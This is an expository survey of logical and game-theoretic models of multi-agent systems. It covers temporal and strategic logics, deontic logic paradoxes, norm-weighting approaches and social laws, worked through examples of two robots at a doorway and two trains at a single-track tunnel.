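# Norms, trust, responsibility and power in multi-agent systems: logical and game-theoretic models

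## How systems of several agents are modelled

A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions jointly determine what happens. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a program, a robot, a person or an organisation. Researchers in logic, game theory and computer science build mathematical models of these systems and use them to define exactly what an agent ought to do, what it has the power to do, what it is responsible for, and when another agent may trust it.

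An organisation that runs every agent in a system can often manage without such definitions, because it can inspect and change any program that misbehaves. It cannot do this to agents that other organisations run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an internal pipeline under one owner, a marketplace where several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs. In the last two settings, failures can arise between agents that no single organisation's controls reach. Markets of agents may also run too fast for direct human oversight, as Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies*. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes an office building where the parties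 have partly conflicting interests, so the agents that represent them do not form a team.

Building each agent well doesn't remove the problem. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) gives the example of a fleet of a hundred fishing boats that receives a whale warning. Ninety boats turn back, ten keep fishing, and only those ten come home with a catch. Well-behaved agents can therefore lose out to the others, and fewer may behave well next time.

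Ordinary words like "responsible" are too imprecise to settle disputes in such settings. Suppose two delivery robots from different firms drive into the same doorway and jam. Both are responsible if that means having moved, or if it means having been able to prevent the jam, since either could have waited. But one could equally say that neither is responsible, since neither could have caused the jam alone. A human arbitrator can get by without a precise definition, but someone has to specify one before a program can report violations or assign costs.

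### Two robots and one door

Robots 1 and 2 stand on opposite sides of a doorway wide enough for only one robot at a time, and each has to get to the other side. Five states are enough to model everything that can happen.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Start | both robots are waiting at the door | Start, One, Two, Jam |
| One | only robot 1 is through | One, Both |
| Two | only robot 2 is through | Two, Both |
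| Both | both robots are through | Both |
| Jam | the robots are stuck in the doorway | Jam |

This is a Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, a relation that specifies which states can follow each state, and a label on each state that lists the basic facts true there. The facts here are *through1*, *through2* and *jam*. Every state needs at least one successor, so Both and Jam lead back to themselves. A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows, and represents one possible complete history.

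So far the graph contains no agents. *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2011) adds them by labelling each arrow with the agent whose action causes it. This works as long as agents move one at a time, but it fails for the arrow from Start to Jam, which two robots cause together.

### From a graph to a game

The standard solution is the concurrent game structure from *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002). In each state every agent has at least one available action, all agents choose simultaneously, and the combination of their choices (the joint action) determines the next state. At Start each robot can go or wait. At One only robot 2 has a choice, at Two only robot 1 does, and in Both and Jam neither does. A Kripke structure is the special case with a single agent.

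A strategy specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. Alur and colleagues let the choice depend on the whole history so far, while Ågotnes lets it depend only on the current state. Strategies of the second kind, such as "wait at Start, go at Two", are called memoryless. A coalition is any set of agents, including a single agent or none, and it acts by giving each member a strategy. This usually leaves many paths possible, since agents outside the coalition can still act freely. A strategy profile gives every agent a strategy, which leaves exactly one path in a game without chance.

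The model does not yet give a robot any reason to prefer one path to another, so we add payoffs. A robot gets a payoff of 2 for passing first, 1 for passing second, 0 if neither robot moves and −5 in a jam. We treat the meeting at the door as a single encounter. Each cell below gives the next state, then robot 1's payoff and robot 2's.

| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits | Start: 0, 0 | Two: 1, 2 |
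| Robot 1 goes | One: 2, 1 | Jam: −5, −5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no agent can raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. "Robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits" is an equilibrium because robot 1 would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and robot 2 would drop from 1 to −5 by going. "Robot 2 goes, robot 1 waits" is another, for the same reason. In a third, each robot goes with probability 1/4. Going then earns 2 × 3/4 − 5 × 1/4 = 1/4 on average, and waiting also earns 1 × 1/4 = 1/4, so neither robot gains by switching. In this equilibrium the robots jam in one encounter out of sixteen, and each earns less than the 1 it would get by always letting the other pass first. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which of the three the robots will play. If each robot plays its part in the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff, both go and they jam.

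The result of an action may be uncertain, for example because the floor is slippery. A concurrent stochastic game replaces the single next state with a probability distribution over next states. If a robot that tries to wait slides into the doorway one time in ten, then "robot 1 waits, robot 2 goes" leads to Two with probability 0.9 and to Jam with probability 0.1. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses games of this type. Its strategies may also be random, assigning a probability to every available action in each state, and payoffs accumulate at each step along the path.

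### Formulas about time and about ability

Two formal languages describe what can happen in these models. Each temporal statement in Computation Tree Logic (CTL) starts with A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") and then uses one of the temporal operators ○ ("in the next state"), ◇ ("eventually"), □ ("always") or U ("until"). E◇*jam* means that some path leads to a jam, and A□¬*jam* means that no path ever does (¬ is "not", and ∧ below is "and").

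Alur and colleagues introduced Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), which replaces CTL's path quantifiers A and E with a coalition in double brackets. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩◇φ is true in a state if the members of C have strategies that eventually make φ true, whatever the other agents do. ATL can still express both CTL quantifiers. "On some path" becomes what all agents can achieve together, and "on all paths" becomes what the empty coalition can ensure, which is whatever happens regardless of the agents' choices.

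| Formula | Reading | States where it is true |
|---|---|---|
| E◇*through1* | robot 1 may get through | Start, One, Two, Both |
| A◇*through1* | robot 1 gets through whatever happens | One, Both |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇*through1* | robot 1 can ensure that it gets through | One, Two, Both |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬*jam* | robot 1 can ensure that no jam ever occurs | Start, One, Two, Both |
| ⟨⟨2⟩⟩□¬*through1* | robot 2 can keep robot 1 out for good | Jam |
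| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩◇(*through1* ∧ *through2*) | together they can get both through | Start, One, Two, Both |

At Start, it is possible that robot 1 gets through, but robot 1 cannot ensure it. Alur and colleagues give a practical example of this difference, the memory protocol of the Gigamax multiprocessor. Its verifiers had used a CTL formula to require that no processor is ever permanently locked out of a memory cell, but the formula only guaranteed that the processors could cooperate to give each one access. The ATL counterpart guarantees access even if the other processors do not cooperate, which is closer to the intended requirement.

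In the third and fifth rows, robot 1 cannot ensure at Start that it gets through, but robot 2 cannot stop it from doing so either. Robot 1 may go if robot 2 waits, and may wait and then follow if robot 2 goes. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, makes the general point for coalition logic, which is roughly ATL for single steps. A coalition cannot ensure an outcome when, for each of its actions, the other agents have a response that prevents the outcome. But they may need a different response to each action, and they must choose without seeing which action the coalition takes. In every turn-based game of the kind Alur and colleagues study, by contrast, either a coalition can enforce an outcome or the remaining agents can prevent it.

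When the model includes chance, the formulas include a probability. On the slippery floor, robot 1 can no longer rule out a jam, but it can ensure with probability at least 0.9 that the next state is not Jam. Probabilistic ATL, the language that Mu and Najib extend, can express this guarantee.

In ATL, each temporal operator must come directly after a coalition, so a formula cannot require a single strategy to meet several temporal conditions at once. ATL\* lifts this restriction, so it can express that robot 1 has a single strategy that never leads to a jam and also gets robot 1 through if robot 2 ever gets through. This is true at Start, because robot 1 can wait until robot 2 has passed and then go.

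### What an agent believes

The models so far describe only what agents can do. Logicians add beliefs by specifying, for each agent and each state, the set of states that the agent considers possible there. The formula B₁φ, "robot 1 believes φ", is true in a state if φ is true in every state that robot 1 considers possible there.

The actual state need not be among those an agent considers possible, so beliefs can be false. Suppose the robots are at Start but a faulty camera leads robot 1 to consider only Two possible. Then B₁*through2* is true although *through2* is false. Robot 1 also believes that it can get through on its own, since it could at Two. If it acts on that belief, it may cause a jam. If instead the state is Two and robot 1 considers both Start and Two possible, going would succeed, but robot 1 doesn't believe that it would.

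### Checking a formula by machine

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formula is true in a given model. Clarke and Emerson, and Queille and Sifakis, started the field in 1981, according to *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011). For ATL, the algorithm labels states, and the door example is small enough to label by hand.

To find the states where ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇*through1* is true, the algorithm first labels those where *through1* is already true, One and Both. It then labels any state where robot 1 has an action that leads to a labelled state whatever robot 2 does. Two qualifies because going leads to Both. Start does not, because going may end in Jam and waiting may leave the robots at Start. On the second pass Two is also labelled, but Start still fails for the same reasons, so the algorithm stops with One, Two and Both.

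For "always", the algorithm removes labels instead of adding them. To check ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬*jam*, it labels every state except Jam, then removes the label from any state where robot 1 cannot keep the next state inside the labelled set. Robot 1 can do this at Start by waiting, and no arrow leads to Jam from One, Two or Both, so all four states keep their labels. When one formula contains another, the algorithm first labels the states where the inner formula holds, then treats that formula as a basic fact.

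How long such a computation takes depends on the language and on what the agents can observe. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources that they require as the input grows:

- P: an algorithm solves the problem in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP: every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory suffices, though the time may be much longer.
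- EXPTIME: exponential time suffices.
- #P: the task is to count the solutions of an NP problem, for instance how many coalitions succeed.
- Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer on every input.

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

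ATL does well by this measure. Alur and colleagues prove that model checking is P-complete and takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. But the number of transitions can grow quickly with the number of agents, because each joint action in each state counts as one. The door example has ten transitions, while ten robots with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in a single state. The number of states is also typically exponential in the length of the program or design that the model comes from.

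Model checking for ATL\* is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. This high complexity comes from the length of the formula, and for formulas of bounded length the problem is in P. Practical tools are therefore possible, and *ATL\*AS* (2025) presents one.

Alur and colleagues also consider agents that see only some of the facts, so their strategies can depend only on what they have seen. This makes ATL model checking harder. It is EXPTIME-complete if every coalition in the formula is a single agent, and undecidable if coalitions can contain several such agents, even when the agents take turns.

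## Obligation and permission in logic

The formulas so far describe what the robots can do, but they cannot express that robot 1 ought to wait. Deontic logic adds operators for obligation and permission. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made it a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Most later systems extend or repair a benchmark system called standard deontic logic.

### Obligation as truth in every ideal world

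A model of standard deontic logic contains a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things could go, such as one history of the two robots at the door. For each world, the model specifies which worlds are ideal relative to it. In the usual treatment, which *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality* (2022) restates before offering an alternative, O*p*, "it is obligatory that *p*", is true if *p* holds in every ideal world. P*p*, "it is permitted that *p*", is true if *p* holds in at least one. The operators are duals, meaning that *p* is permitted exactly when not-*p* is not obligatory. And *p* is forbidden when not-*p* is obligatory.

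Suppose the ideal histories at the door are those in which both robots get through. A jam is then forbidden, because no robot ever gets out of one. Either robot may pass first, but neither order is obligatory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists two axioms that matter below:

- Consequence: if O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*.
- No conflict: if O*p*, then not O¬*p*. This holds because every world has at least one ideal world, where *p* and ¬*p* cannot both be true.

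O*p* does not imply *p*, since the actual world need not be ideal. The robots can jam even though jams are forbidden. Alan Ross Anderson expressed the same idea by saying that *p* is obligatory if *p* being false necessarily means that someone has violated a norm. Computer scientists do something similar when they model norms as forbidden transitions between states.

The logic has odd results even in simple cases. If Ann ought to mail a letter, then she ought to mail it or burn it, because "mailed or burned" is true wherever "mailed" is. Burning the letter would fulfil this second obligation. Logicians call this Ross's paradox.

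### Chisholm's paradox

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when an agent violates another obligation, such as the obligation to apologise if it breaks a promise. Any system whose agents sometimes break rules needs such obligations. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot express them properly. In the derivation below, *g* means that Jones goes to help the neighbours and *t* means that Jones tells them in advance that he is coming. The first four lines are Chisholm's sentences.

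| Line | Formula | Meaning or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | Jones ought to go |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | it ought to be that if Jones goes, Jones tells them |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | if Jones does not go, Jones ought not to tell them |
| 4 | ¬*g* | Jones does not go |
| 5 | O*t* | from 1 and 2, by Consequence |
| 6 | O¬*t* | from 3 and 4 |
| 7 | ¬O¬*t* | from 5, by No conflict |
| 8 | contradiction | 6 and 7 |

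Jones's situation is not contradictory, so the problem must be in the translation or the logic. Each of the main repairs requires giving up something different.

| Repair | What it gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write line 2 as *g* → O*t* | line 2, and so line 5 | the new line 2 follows from line 4 |
| Write line 3 as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | line 3, and so line 6 | the new line 3 follows from line 1 |
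| Allow conflicting obligations | No conflict, and so line 7 | everything becomes obligatory |
| Distinguish ideal from actual obligations | the assumption that O means the same in lines 5 and 6 | it is unclear which kind should guide Jones |
| Read "if" in lines 2 and 3 as "if it were the case that" | line 2 in its original form, and so line 5 | Jones ought to go and also not to tell |
| Attach times to obligations | the assumption that lines 5 and 6 hold at the same time | some cases involve no passage of time |
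| Use a special operator for conditional obligation | the step from 3 and 4 to 6 | Jones may get no unconditional instruction |

The first two repairs fail because "if *p* then *q*" is true in this logic whenever *p* is false. Given that Jones stays at home, "if Jones goes, then Jones ought to tell them" is true, and so is "if Jones goes, then Jones ought to set fire to the barn".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* tests several of the other repairs on the example of a promise to help a friend on Friday. Under the "if it were the case" reading, someone who will break the promise ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it. José Carmo and Andrew Jones avoid this by separating ideal from actual obligations. But in their system, a person who decides to break the promise has an actual obligation to apologise even while they can still keep it. This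 makes obligations too easy to escape, since a bad intention would be enough. Attaching times to the obligations works better in this example, because the obligation is to help until Friday and to apologise afterwards. It helps less with a rule such as "there must be no fence, and if there is one it must be white", where the violation and the remedy exist at the same time.

### Conditional obligation and the ranking of worlds

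The special operator is O(*q*|*p*), "*q* is obligatory given *p*". To interpret it, the model ranks worlds from best to worst instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. O(*q*|*p*) is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. Plain O*q* means that *q* holds in the best worlds overall. Here is one ranking for Jones:

| Rank | Jones goes | Jones tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
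| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

Jones goes in the best world, so O*g* is true. The best world where Jones goes is one where Jones tells them, so O(*t*|*g*) is true. The best world where Jones stays at home is one where Jones does not tell them, so O(¬*t*|¬*g*) is true. All three formulas are compatible with Jones staying at home, and none follows from the others. For instance, swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes only O(¬*t*|¬*g*) false.

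This approach accepts deontic detachment, the step from O*g* and O(*t*|*g*) to O*t*. It rejects factual detachment, the step from ¬*g* and O(¬*t*|¬*g*) to O¬*t*, because Jones's staying at home does not change what happens in the best world. But then it is hard to see how the contrary-to-duty obligation helps Jones, who is at home and wants to know whether to call.

The usual answer is to allow factual detachment only once the condition can no longer be changed. After the last bus has left, Jones ought not to say that help is coming. James Forrester's 1984 example shows why the restriction matters. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose that Doe will kill her but could still refrain. Unrestricted factual detachment then implies that he ought to kill her gently. The restriction blocks this conclusion, leaving only the obligation not to kill her.

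Some philosophers and most linguists also dislike treating "if ... ought" as a single idiom. The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed that "if" narrows the worlds being considered and "ought" then selects the best of those left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her account supports much the same inferences as the special "if ... ought" operator, so the choice between them matters more for linguistics than for programming an agent.

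### Norms as rules without truth values

All these logics treat obligations as statements that are true or false. But an instruction such as "wait at the door" is neither. If logic is about which truths follow from which, it is not obvious how one instruction could follow from another. This problem is known as Jørgensen's dilemma.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, does not assign truth values to norms. It represents a norm as a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning that *x* is required when condition *a* holds. The input is a set of facts. The output consists of the requirements of every norm whose condition follows from those facts, together with the logical consequences of those requirements.

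Jones's norms are (always, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*), and the input is ¬*g*. The first and third norms apply, so the output contains *g* and ¬*t*. Some versions of the logic also use requirements as conditions, so *g* triggers the second norm and the output contains both *t* and ¬*t*. Constrained versions prevent this by setting aside just enough norms to make the output consistent with the facts. Since *g* contradicts the fact that Jones stays at home, they set aside the first norm, and the output is ¬*t*.

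This output gives Jones a usable instruction but no longer records that he ought to have gone. A program that looks for violations must therefore also check the full list of norms. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, add that input/output logics cannot handle norms about norms, such as a rule that smoking ought to be forbidden wherever drinking is forbidden.

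### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Von Wright's 1951 system applied "obligatory" to acts, while standard deontic logic applies it to propositions. In *How deontic logic ought to be*, Goranko uses von Wright's terms to describe this as a shift from ought-to-do to ought-to-be. The difference matters when there are several agents, because "there ought to be no jam" doesn't specify which robot has to prevent one.

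STIT (short for "seeing to it that") logic can specify the agent. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the possible futures into groups. The agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in every future compatible with its choice. The deliberative version, which we use here, also requires that *p* could have turned out false. We write stit₁*p* for "robot 1 sees to it that *p*".

If robot 1 waits at the door, it sees to it that there is no jam at this step, since a jam was possible and waiting rules it out. If robot 1 goes and robot 2 happens to wait, robot 1 gets through but does not see to it that it gets through, because the same choice could have ended in a jam. The ATL formulas above describe what robot 1 could ensure by some strategy, whereas STIT describes what it ensures by its actual choice. Definitions of active responsibility build on the STIT operator.

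STIT can also separate two rules that sound alike:

- O¬stit₁*jam*: robot 1 ought not to see to it that there is a jam.
- O stit₁¬*jam*: robot 1 ought to see to it that there is no jam.

Robot 1 obeys the first rule whatever it does, because no robot can cause a jam alone. If the rule applies to both robots, both can comply and still jam. Robot 1 has to wait to obey the second rule, so if that rule applies to both robots, they comply by waiting and neither gets through.

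These formulas put O in front of the STIT operator. They are based on the assumption that what an agent ought to do is whatever it ought to be the case that the agent does. John Horty challenged this assumption in 2001 with a gambling example. An agent has $5 and can either keep it or gamble it, in which case the agent ends up with $10 or nothing. In the best world the agent gambles and wins, so it ought to be the case that the agent gambles. But it does not seem that the agent ought to gamble, since the agent could just as well lose everything.

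Horty's own account ranks actions instead of worlds. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents choose, and the reverse is not true. When the number of actions is finite, an agent ought to see to it that *p* if every undominated action guarantees *p*. Gambling may do better or worse than keeping the money, so neither action dominates and neither is obligatory. The same is true for the robots, because going is better if the other robot waits, and waiting is better if the other robot goes. Horty's critics have replied that the gambling example may not count against other ways of interpreting O, and that similar examples arise where no agent is involved.

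### The miners' puzzle

Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane published a case in 2010 that is a problem for most of these accounts. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one saves none. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides between the shafts and nine miners survive.

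| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

It seems clear that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But standard deontic logic forbids blocking neither, because in every ideal world they block the right shaft and save ten miners. Conditional obligations with unrestricted factual detachment also fail. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. If we instead treat the miners' location like another agent's choice and compare actions by dominance, no action dominates any other, so blocking neither is still not obligatory.

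Comparing the average number of miners saved gives the intuitive answer. If *x* is the probability that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10*x* miners on average. This exceeds the 9 saved by blocking neither shaft only if *x* is greater than 0.9. At even odds, the rescuers should block neither shaft. If they then hear voices from shaft A and become certain the miners are there, blocking A saves ten instead of nine and becomes obligatory, although the miners have not moved.

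One could reasonably say that, relative to the facts, the rescuers ought to have blocked A all along and just didn't know it. But an agent that has to decide before it knows the facts needs an "ought" relative to its information.

### Choosing the action with the highest expected value

In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) builds this kind of "ought" into a logic called Deontic Action Model Logic. Each world has a number for how desirable it is, and a separate model describes the agent's available actions. An action's expected deontic value is the average value of the worlds the agent would consider possible after taking it. An agent ought to perform an action on the assumption φ if φ is true after the action and no alternative has a higher expected deontic value.

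In the miners' case the values are the numbers of lives saved, and under the logic the agent ought to block neither shaft. Cignarale also gives an example with two agents. Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but never if the patient has a certain allergy, while the second works 40% of the time either way. Alice does not know whether the patient is allergic, so for her the first drug is worth (100 + 0)/2 = 50 and the second 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells Alice, the value of the first drug drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second. One can therefore derive in the logic that Bethany ought to tell her.

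One limitation of the logic is that when two actions tie for the highest value, the agent ought to do each of them, even if it can do only one. Another is that all the worlds the agent considers possible are treated as equally likely. Other probabilities are left to later work.

A more serious problem is that one of the printed axioms makes "the agent ought to do α on the assumption not-φ" equivalent to "α is possible, and the agent is not obliged to do α on the assumption φ". If φ is a contradiction, no action satisfies the definition of obligation for φ, so the axiom makes every possible action obligatory, including blocking shaft A, which is not obligatory under Cignarale's own definition. The axiom needs the extra condition that α has the highest expected value.

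### Minimising weighted violations

Engesser and Ciabattoni list the norms explicitly and give each one a weight. The agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms. Obligations and prohibitions apply only to simple facts, not to combinations such as "mailed or burned", so Ross's paradox cannot arise. Conflicting norms do not produce a contradiction. The logic is doxastic, meaning it includes beliefs. Without beliefs, checking whether a set of formulas can be true together is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic.

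The main example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist.

| Decision | Cost if no cyclist | Cost if cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

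If there is no cyclist but the car cannot rule one out, it should move right relative to the facts but not relative to its beliefs, because the logic assumes the worst case consistent with those beliefs. The two answers always agree if the agent's beliefs are true and the norms depend only on what it believes, as in "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". For norms of this form, existing software for weighted partial MaxSAT can compute the best decision relative to the agent's beliefs. Weighted partial MaxSAT is the problem of meeting all hard constraints while minimising the total weight of the soft constraints broken.

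Weights also handle Chisholm's case. Jones violates one norm by staying at home and a second by staying at home after promising to come. For any positive weights, violating both norms is worse than violating only the first. If Jones stays at home, the best remaining option is therefore to say nothing.

The two logics handle ignorance differently. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the worlds an agent considers possible because those worlds need not be equally likely. But judging actions by their worst case can also give poor results. Rescuers who did so would block neither shaft even if they were 99% sure that the miners were in shaft A. One miner would then die, whereas blocking A would lead to 0.1 deaths on average.

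### Whether weights turn duty into utility

Engesser and Ciabattoni describe their approach as "a sort of utilitarian perspective". One objection is that violations of duties cannot simply be added up. Suppose a delivery robot can avoid eleven late deliveries, each a violation with weight 1, by endangering a cyclist, a violation with weight 10. Under their approach, the robot ought to endanger the cyclist. Most people would say that no number of late deliveries justifies this.

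In one reply, the linguist Daniel Lassiter, whose work Cignarale follows, takes the numbers to measure how morally good a world is, not how much the agent wants it. A robot's payoff for getting through the door first would therefore not count. This answers the charge that duty becomes self-interest, but not the objection about the cyclist, since a utilitarian also adds up moral value.

Weights can express strict priorities. If endangering a cyclist has weight 12, eleven minor violations with weight 1 each cannot outweigh it. For any finite list of norms, a designer can give each norm more weight than all the less important ones together. A designer can also exclude some decisions from the start. Trade-offs remain between violations of equal importance, such as endangering one cyclist or two. But an agent has to choose in such cases, and a logic that only detects the conflict doesn't help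 it do so.

The objection has more force against Cignarale's logic, in which the obligation is the best available action, so an agent that takes that action has no unmet duty to record. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, by contrast, a car that rightly stays put still violates the norm about emergency vehicles, and the violation can be recorded. Cignarale's logic also has no operator for permission yet, so it cannot express that an agent may do less than the best or has done more than duty requires.

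## Norms as limits on behaviour

Deontic logic analyses what follows from a set of obligations, but someone still has to choose them. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, treat that choice as a design problem. They look for rules, called social laws, that let programs by different programmers operate side by side, and they try the idea out on mobile robots. The designer fixes the laws before the system starts so that agents, like drivers who all keep right, don't have to negotiate every time they meet.

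Later work defines such laws on the Kripke structures introduced above. A normative system is a set of forbidden transitions between states. The only restriction is that every state must keep at least one allowed transition, so that agents always have a lawful way to continue. Implementing a normative system means deleting its forbidden transitions from the graph.

An engineer can sometimes make a violation impossible, for example by fitting a train with brakes that engage at every red signal. This is called regimentation. Deleting violations from a model can represent regimentation, but it can also represent a system where agents could break the rules and none of them does. The two cases are mathematically identical until some agent disobeys.

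### Two trains and a tunnel

An eastbound and a westbound train are approaching a tunnel with a single track. Each train is either approaching the tunnel, inside it or past it. The trains move in turns, and the eastbound train moves first. With three positions for each train and two possibilities for whose turn it is, the model has 18 states. If both trains are inside, they have collided and neither can move again.

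The table gives the possible moves and a law that applies equally to both trains.

| Train whose turn it is | Other train | Possible moves | Forbidden move |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching | approaching or past | wait, enter | wait |
| approaching | inside | wait, enter | enter |
| inside | approaching or past | stop, leave | stop |
| inside | inside | stay | none |
| past | anywhere | stay | none |

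A law must permit at least one transition from every state, so it cannot forbid collided trains from staying in the tunnel, which is the only thing they can do.

The designer has two objectives. The two trains must never be inside at the same time, which in CTL is A□¬(*inside-east* ∧ *inside-west*). Each train must also eventually get through, which is A◇*past-east* ∧ A◇*past-west*. A normative system is effective for an objective if the objective is true in the initial state after the forbidden transitions are removed.

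This law is effective for both objectives. The eastbound train enters while the westbound train waits, and once the eastbound train leaves, the westbound train enters and leaves. Weaker or cruder laws achieve only one objective. Closing the tunnel to both trains prevents collisions, but neither train gets through. Forbidding only entry into an occupied tunnel also prevents collisions, but a train may then wait forever at an empty tunnel or stop inside it.

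The law is also stricter than necessary. It forbids 10 of the 28 transitions and leaves exactly one in each state, so the trains have no choices left. Five prohibitions would be enough, since the other five apply in states that the trains never reach if they obey. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) recommend laws that constrain agents as little as possible, because agents then have more room to adapt when their abilities or goals change. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge instead propose laws that change existing behaviour as little as possible, arguing that people accept them more readily.

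The five spare prohibitions are still useful once a train has broken the law. Suppose the eastbound train illegally waits at the start and the westbound train enters the tunnel. The full law then requires the eastbound train to stay out until the tunnel is clear, whereas the shorter law lets it drive in and collide. These prohibitions are contrary-to-duty obligations, but they cause no paradox here because each one belongs to a particular state.

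### Whether an effective law exists

The feasibility problem is to decide whether any normative system achieves a given objective in a given model. Even the tunnel example has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates, because ten states offer two moves, and in each of them a normative system can forbid the first move, the second or neither.

Feasibility is NP-complete for objectives in CTL. It is in NP because, given a proposed law, an algorithm can delete the forbidden transitions and check the objective in polynomial time. The objective that the system eventually visits every state shows why the problem is hard. A law forbids the same moves in a state no matter how the system got there. So if a lawful route returns to a state before covering all the others, the system can repeat that loop forever and never visit the rest. An effective law therefore exists only if some route from the start visits every state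 without repeating any, and if there is such a route, a law can prescribe it. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

Some objectives are much easier. If the designer only wants to prevent collisions, the labelling algorithm for "always" labels the states from which the system can avoid a collision forever. The law then forbids every transition that leaves the labelled set.

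### Normative Temporal Logic

*On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) introduced Normative Temporal Logic, which lets a designer compare several laws in one formula. The logic replaces the CTL quantifiers "on all paths" and "on some path" with obligation and permission under a named normative system. If η is a normative system, O_η◇*p* means that *p* eventually becomes true on every path that complies with η, and P_η◇*p* means that it does so on at least one such path. When η forbids nothing, the two operators are the same as the CTL quantifiers.

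If L is the tunnel law and *c* means that a collision occurs, then O_L□¬*c* is true, because no lawful path contains a collision. If N is the normative system that forbids nothing, P_N◇*c* is also true, so the law rules out collisions that could otherwise happen. Because every state must keep a lawful transition, O_η○*p* and O_η○¬*p* are never both true. Obligations therefore cannot conflict, as in standard deontic logic.

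In this logic, however, whatever happens on all lawful paths is obligatory, even if no rule was meant to require it. Under L, it is obligatory that the eastbound train passes first, but only because that train happened to have the first turn. The language also has no names for agents, so a formula cannot express whose obligation it is.

The complexity of model checking depends on the form of the input. The model may be an explicit list of states or a compact symbolic description, and the norms named in the formula may be defined or left undefined. The four resulting model-checking problems range from P-complete to EXPTIME-hard. Leaving a norm undefined makes model checking harder because the algorithm then has to search for a suitable one, a task that includes the feasibility problem.

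### When only some agents comply

The work described so far assumes that all agents obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) noted that this assumption suits a system with one designer, but that agents with different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. Agents may also break a law by accident, for instance because the message announcing it never reached them. Incentives and sanctions can make obedience more attractive, but knowing what happens when they fail is still useful.

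In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) delete only the forbidden transitions of the agents that comply. They call a coalition sufficient if the law is effective whenever all its members comply, whatever agents outside it do, and necessary if the law is effective only when they all comply.

To ensure that the trains never collide under law L, compliance by both trains is necessary. If only the eastbound train complies, it enters and the westbound train may enter too. If only the westbound train complies, the eastbound train may wait until the other has entered and then collide with it. If the law instead forbids the westbound train to enter before the eastbound train has passed, the westbound train's compliance is sufficient, whatever the eastbound train does. However, the westbound train then waits forever if the eastbound train breaks down on its approach.

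Ågotnes and colleagues' own example has four agents at a conference that share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. They take turns, each picks up one item at a time, and the norm requires an agent that has everything it needs to release it all on its next turn. The objective is that every agent gets what it needs again and again. (This works only if agents hold on to what they have until their set is complete.)

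If *a* never gives back the printer, *b* can never work, and vice versa, so it is necessary that both comply. This is not sufficient, since *c* and *d* could keep both scanners, and one of them has to comply as well.

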